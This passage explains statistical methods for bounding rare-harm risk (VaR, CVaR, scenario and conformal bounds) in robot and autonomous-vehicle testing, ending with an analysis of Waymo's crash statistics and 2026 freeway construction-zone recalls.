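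The analogy with vehicles is weak in several respects. Trading losses are already measured in money, whereas a vehicle regulator would first have to decide how to compare a broken leg with a death, and the CVaR would depend on that decision. Banks use the figure to set aside capital, much like the deposit in Majumdar and Pavone's story of a Robot Certification Agency, but capital that can cover a trading loss cannot undo a pedestrian's death. Banks also see gains or losses every trading day, while a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that met the EU's indicative target would go nearly three years between deaths on average, so a tail estimate for the fleet is much harder to check. A bank's losses fall first on its owners, but many of a vehicle's victims are people outside it who never agreed to the risk.

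These differences are stronger objections to making every vehicle minimise CVaR than to making companies report it. A safety case could give the fleet's expected harm per month and its expected harm in the worst one month in twenty, with deaths and injuries listed separately. Residents could then compare two companies without understanding how either company's vehicles choose their actions.

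## How can a promise about rare harm be checked?

If a company reports its fleet's expected harm in the worst 5% of months, a year of operation will probably not include even one such month. Engineers can collect data faster in simulators and on test tracks, but they still see too few of the worst cases whenever α is small.

### Ten cases out of 10,000

At α = 0.001, only ten of 10,000 trials fall in the tail. Suppose the worst 0.1% of a delivery robot's trips usually cost 50, but one trip in 100,000 ends in an accident that costs 10,000. Accidents then make up 1% of the tail, and the true CVaR is 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 149.5.

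About 90% of test campaigns with 10,000 trials will contain no accident and produce an estimate of 50. About 9% will contain exactly one accident, which makes up a tenth of the observed tail and raises the estimate to 1,045. The estimates average out to the true value of 149.5, but no single campaign produces an estimate near it, and about nine in ten make the robot look safer than it is.

### A bound from the worst trial

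Instead of estimating the tail, an engineer can look for a number that is very probably above it. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, use the largest cost in N independent trials as an upper bound on VaR. The reasoning is short:

1. Let v be the true VaR at level α. By definition, a single trial costs less than v with probability at most 1 − α.
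2. The trials are independent, so all N of them cost less than v with probability at most (1 − α)^N.
3. Otherwise, at least one trial costs v or more. The largest observed cost is therefore at least v with probability at least 1 − (1 − α)^N.

With 50 trials and α = 0.1, the chance that the bound fails is at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the engineer has 99.5% confidence in it. This result holds for any cost distribution, regardless of how many joints the robot has.

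Akella, Ahmadi and Ames tested the bound on three known distributions at four values of α, using 5,000 samples each time. All 360 bounds were at or above the true VaR, but some were loose. For a standard normal distribution, even the tightest of 30 bounds was 0.78 standard deviations above the true VaR at α = 0.01, compared with 0.07 at α = 0.001.

A trial counts as harmful if its cost exceeds some limit. If about 3/α trials pass without harm, we can be 95% confident that the probability of harm in a trial is at most α. The table also shows how long a fleet that makes 20,000 trips a day would take to complete that many trials.

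| Probability of harm to rule out | Harmless trials needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 22 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3.6 hours |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 150 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 410 years |

According to Akella and colleagues' survey of risk-aware robotics, current standards for products such as cars, factory robots and flight software call for failure probabilities of one in 10,000, one in a million, one in a billion or lower. Showing a rate below one in a million at 95% confidence requires about 3 million trials if none fails, or about 4.7 million if the test plan allows for up to one failure.

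### Why a bound on CVaR needs a ceiling

The scenario bound limits how often costs exceed the largest one observed, but not how large those costs can be, and CVaR depends on both. *Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) therefore assumes a known upper limit on the cost and assigns that value to all the probability that the trials could have missed.

Let m be the largest observed cost, ℓ the ceiling and ε the probability of exceeding m that the trials cannot rule out. If ε is smaller than α, the worst possibility is that a share ε/α of the tail costs ℓ and the rest costs m, so

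CVaR_α(Z) ≤ m + (ε/α)(ℓ − m)

with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

Suppose an engineer tests the delivery robot's fast option in 300 encounters and the worst outcome is a near miss with a cost of 5. At 95% confidence, ε is 0.01. The ceiling is 100, the cost of a collision, so the bound on CVaR at α = 0.02 is 5 + 0.5 × 95 = 52.5. This equals the CVaR calculated earlier for a robot that collides once in 100 encounters, because 300 harmless trials rule out collision rates above about 1% but not lower ones. With 3,000 harmless trials, the bound falls to 9.75. With fewer than 149 trials, ε exceeds α and the bound equals the ceiling.

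If the ceiling on the loss were 1,000, the bound on CVaR after 300 trials would be 502.5. Without a ceiling, no number of trials can bound CVaR, because an outcome too rare to appear in them could cause a loss of any size. Some losses have a natural ceiling. For example, a robot in a room cannot miss its target by more than the length of the room. For injuries, somebody has to decide how bad the worst accident could be, and the bound depends directly on that decision.

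### Turning a rule into a number

To apply these bounds, an engineer needs one number for each trial. A common way to get it is signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen and when, such as "always stay at least 0.5 m from people" or "reach the door within 300 seconds". Each rule comes with a robustness score, which is positive if the trip obeyed the rule and negative if it did not. The size of the score shows how much room there was to spare:

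- For "always", the score is the smallest margin at any time during the trip.
- For "at some time", it is the largest.
- For two rules joined by "and", it is the smaller of their two scores.

Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from people and come within 1 m of the door in time. Its closest approach to a person is 0.8 m, which leaves a margin of 0.3 m. It gets within 0.4 m of the door in time, which leaves a margin of 0.6 m. The trip's score is the smaller margin, 0.3 m. Changing the sign turns the score into a loss, and the engineer can then compute its VaR or CVaR.

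This measure scores "always" by the worst moment of the whole trip, so it catches the plan described earlier that met a CVaR limit at every step but collided in every sampled future. However, a score in metres measures how close the robot came to somebody, not how badly it would have hurt them. Combining a distance rule with a speed rule also requires deciding how many metres per second count as equal to one metre.

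### Two lane-keeping controllers

Akella and colleagues compare two neural network controllers that steered a simulated car through a left turn. One had learned by imitation, and the other was based on barrier functions. Each drove 1,000 times from random starting positions. The car had to stay within 2.25 simulator units of the planned path. In the table, a positive loss means the car broke this rule, and the first three rows are upper bounds calculated from the trials.

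| Measure | Imitation | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | −0.25 | −0.38 |
| VaR, α = 0.05 | 0.46 | 1.13 |
| CVaR, α = 0.15 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Runs that obeyed the rule | 97.5% | 86.3% |

The barrier-function controller stayed closer to the path on average, but it broke the rule more than five times as often, and its worst runs were worse. An engineer who compared only the averages would have chosen the wrong controller for this rule.

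The barrier-function controller had trouble mostly at the start. After the first ten seconds, its VaR was −0.79, compared with 0.46 for the imitation controller, so it was much safer. The overall ranking therefore depends on how far off course the cars start. The researchers drew the starting positions evenly from a fixed range. If real cars usually begin the turn near the middle of the lane, the barrier-function controller could be the better choice.

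The imitation controller's VaR bound is positive although it broke the rule in only 2.5% of runs, fewer than the 5% in the tail. This is probably because the method allows for sampling error across the whole observed distribution. With 1,000 trials at 95% confidence, the allowance is 4.3 percentage points, so the bound on the 5% VaR is roughly the loss that only seven runs exceeded. At α = 0.001, this method would need about 1.8 million trials to give any bound without a known maximum loss, whereas the scenario bound needs about 3,000.

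### Checking the check

The survey also describes tests of a four-legged robot that had to avoid four obstacles for 15 seconds. The researchers chose the positions of the obstacles, the goal and the start at random. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials, which gives 99.5% confidence that it would stay safe in at least 90% of such trials. That promise is weak because it allows a failure rate of up to one in ten.

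In a separate study, researchers ran 300 trials each for a four-legged robot and a team of small wheeled robots, enough for 95% confidence about the worst 1% of outcomes. They then generated 20,000 further trajectories to approximate the true VaR, and both bounds held. In randomised tests on real machines, the robots always reached their goals without hitting anything.

The 20,000 trajectories confirm the statistics in two cases, but their obstacles and starting positions were generated in the same way as those in the original trials, so they don't test whether the layouts resemble a building site or a pavement. The guarantee is also an average over layouts. A robot that fails at every narrow doorway can pass if narrow doorways make up less than 1% of the random layouts, even though it would fail every time for someone who lives behind one.

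### Getting by with fewer trials

Akella and colleagues call the number of trials needed the most notable open problem in this kind of checking. Engineers can reduce that number in several ways, each of which replaces some trials with an assumption.

If an engineer assumes that the loss follows a bell curve, a few hundred trials are enough to estimate its mean and standard deviation, and a one-in-a-million loss lies 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. But if one trip in 10,000 has a sensor fault that makes the spread ten times as large, the loss exceeds that level more than 30 times as often as calculated. A thousand trials would probably not include a single fault, so the engineer would have no warning.

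**Importance sampling.** An engineer can test dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, as Greenberg and colleagues did in training, and weight each result by the condition's real probability divided by its probability in the tests. Suppose a pedestrian runs into the road on one trip in 10,000, and the engineer simulates this in every trial. If the car avoids the pedestrian in all 299 trials, the engineer can be 95% confident that it would collide in at most 1% of such encounters, and so on at most one trip in a million. Showing this without over-sampling would take about 3 million trials. The method requires knowing how often pedestrians run out. If they really do so on one trip in 1,000, the true bound is ten times as high. The bound also leaves out collisions that happen in any other way.

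In **adversarial search**, an optimisation program acts as an opponent, varying the weather, the traffic and other road users' movements to find scenarios in which the machine fails. This can expose faults much faster than random testing. But finding a failure does not show how often that scenario occurs, and a search that finds no failures may have missed some. Akella and colleagues note that an engineer can treat the opponent's choices as part of the test conditions, so the scenario bound still applies to trials against that opponent. The bound carries over to the road only if the opponent is at least as difficult as real traffic.

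One way to check a promise about rare harm is to test the system's parts separately. Suppose a car hits an obstacle only if its main detector and its emergency brake both fail. About 3,000 trials of each part can show that each fails at most once in 1,000 times. Multiplying these limits gives a joint failure rate of at most one in a million after only 6,000 trials, with about 90% confidence that both limits hold. This assumes that the failures are independent. If fog disables the brake's sensor in a tenth of the cases where it blinds the detector, the joint failure rate could be one in 10,000.

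Splitting a system into parts makes checking harder when any one part can cause the accident. To keep the total risk from 100 such parts below one in a million, an engineer could limit each part's risk to one in 100 million, which takes about 300 million trials per part to verify. Component tests are usually cheaper than road tests, but Akella and colleagues consider the best way to divide a large system an open problem.

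### When the trials are not independent

All the trial counts above assume that trials are independent and drawn from the same distribution as real use. A fleet's trips are often not independent, because the vehicles share software, weather and roads.

Suppose a fleet makes 3,000 trips a day for 1,000 days without harm. If the trips are independent, this record shows that the rate of harm is below one in a million trips. But if the main danger is a fault that affects every vehicle on the same day, the record contains only 1,000 trials, one per day, and shows only that such faults occur on fewer than about 0.3% of days. If every trip fails on those days, up to 0.3% of all trips could fail, which is 3,000 times the limit calculated for independent trips.

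The distribution can also change between testing and use, as in Akella and colleagues' example of a drone in shifting winds. A robot's own choices can change it too, since the ground it meets depends on its route. A software update changes the system itself, so trips with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

The survey describes a way to detect a change in conditions. The method computes a limit on the robot's expected cost in conditions like those it trained in. If the robot's costs exceed that limit, the conditions have probably changed. The method can detect a change quickly when the costs are common, but when they come from accidents, it detects the change only after people have been hurt.

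### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a predictor's output without assuming how its errors are distributed. In the basic version, the engineer sorts past errors by size and chooses α, the allowed probability that the next error exceeds the margin. With 99 past errors and α = 0.05, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, it exceeds this margin with probability at most 5%. Like the scenario bound, the method needs a lot of data to guarantee a low probability. At α = 0.001, it needs at least 999 past errors.

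Online versions adjust the margin as the robot moves, so they can cope with changing conditions. For example, with α = 0.05 the robot could widen its margin by 19 cm after every miss (an error larger than the margin) and narrow it by 1 cm after every hit. The margin then has no net change only if the robot misses one time in twenty. If the margin stays between 0 and 2 m, the number of misses can differ from 5% of the steps by at most ten, because each miss in place of a hit leaves the margin 20 cm wider. Over 1,000 steps, the robot has between 40 and 60 misses, whatever causes the errors.

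This guarantee covers the long-run frequency of misses, but not their timing. If the margin is 0.1 m and the errors suddenly jump to 2 m, the robot misses ten times in a row before the margin grows large enough. The adaptive regions in Li, Guo and Li's crowd navigation tests also fell short of their target when the crowd changed.

The guarantee also does not limit the size of the misses, so it does not bound CVaR. The miss rate can be 5% whether the robot misjudges people's positions by 1 cm or by 3 m. Conformal methods can also control the average of a loss, which brings them closer to CVaR. For any threshold s chosen in advance, CVaR is at most s plus 1/α times the average excess over s. But controlling this average again requires an upper limit on the loss, because the method has to allow for one future case with the largest possible loss. With a largest possible excess of 95, α = 0.02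 and 999 past trips, this allowance adds 95 / (1,000 × 0.02) = 4.75 to the bound.

That version also requires future trips to resemble past ones. In 2024, Akella and colleagues wrote that researchers had used conformal methods for risk-aware decisions, but not for tail risk. The conformal spectral risk control described earlier has since applied them to tail averages, using sets of obstacle positions computed before the vehicle sets off. If the robot's surroundings change after that, a guarantee about the size of its errors may no longer hold, and an online guarantee covers only how often errors occur.

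### What Waymo's record shows

The largest public test of a driverless system is Waymo's taxi service. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas, weighting the human figures to match where its cars drive. The table gives the approximate number of Waymo crashes and the number expected of human drivers over the same distance.

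| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 180 | 1,020 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury, front-to-rear between vehicles | 88 | 169 | 48% |

The evidence about the average is strong. The human injury figure is adjusted upward because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. An independent study, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's robotaxis, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

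Front-to-rear crashes, though, fell by much less than other types and make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The figures do not show how many of these front-to-rear crashes began with the Waymo car braking.

More severe crashes are rarer, so estimates of their rate are less certain. With three serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still a large benefit. For deaths alone, showing a rate below one per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without a death, slightly more than Waymo had driven. The comparison is also with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, rather than with the careful and competent driver described in legal standards. Waymo does not present the results as proof that its cars are safe enough, and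 makes that judgement separately in its safety case.

The human figures also exclude freeways, so the 82% is not evidence about freeway driving, which Waymo began offering to passengers in November 2025. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists one car that entered a closed freeway construction zone in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five that did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced countermeasures. On May 18, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

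Waymo then recalled the software on 3,871 cars. By June 29, every driverless-capable car had a new version that recognised construction zones better and slowed down when it detected one. But *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that in November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries an imminent hazard. Waymo extended the halt to all five areas where it had offered freeway rides, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

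These entries are consistent with the injury figures, because a car that drives through a construction zone without hurting anybody adds nothing to a count of injury crashes, even if it passes within a metre of a worker. A robustness score for the rule "always stay out of closed lanes" would have counted every entry.

The dates also show that the failures were far from independent. The 13 entries in the recall report fall on only three days, because cars with the same software met similar closures. If workers had been in the way on May 18, seven cars could have hit people that day. For correlated harm like this, the CVaR of a fleet's total cost is more useful than an average per trip.

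It is harder to say whether the closures were unforeseen. Closures are an ordinary part of freeway driving, and by November Waymo had known about this failure for seven months. The April entries exposed a gap in the system, and the November entries showed that the repair did not cover every case. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts six recalls, including earlier ones for quite different gaps: flooded roads, stopped school buses, towed vehicles, and objects such as gates, chains and utility poles.

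A method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good can estimate from a fleet's records how often new kinds of situation will occur. It uses the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If 40 kinds have each occurred once in a million trips, about 40 in every million future trips will bring a kind that has never occurred before, which is nearly one a day for a fleet that makes 20,000 trips a day. The estimate does not show how dangerous the new situations will be. It also holds only while the fleet keeps driving in the same conditions, so a company that moves from city streets to freeways has to start counting again.

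California's restriction remains until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. If the company tested its next version on 299 varied closures and no car entered any of them, it could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1% per closure. A fleet that met 20 closures a night could still average almost one failure every five nights. To show with the same confidence that failures happen less than once a year, Waymo would need about 22,000 closures without an entry. Cars that met the same closure on the same night would count as one trial.
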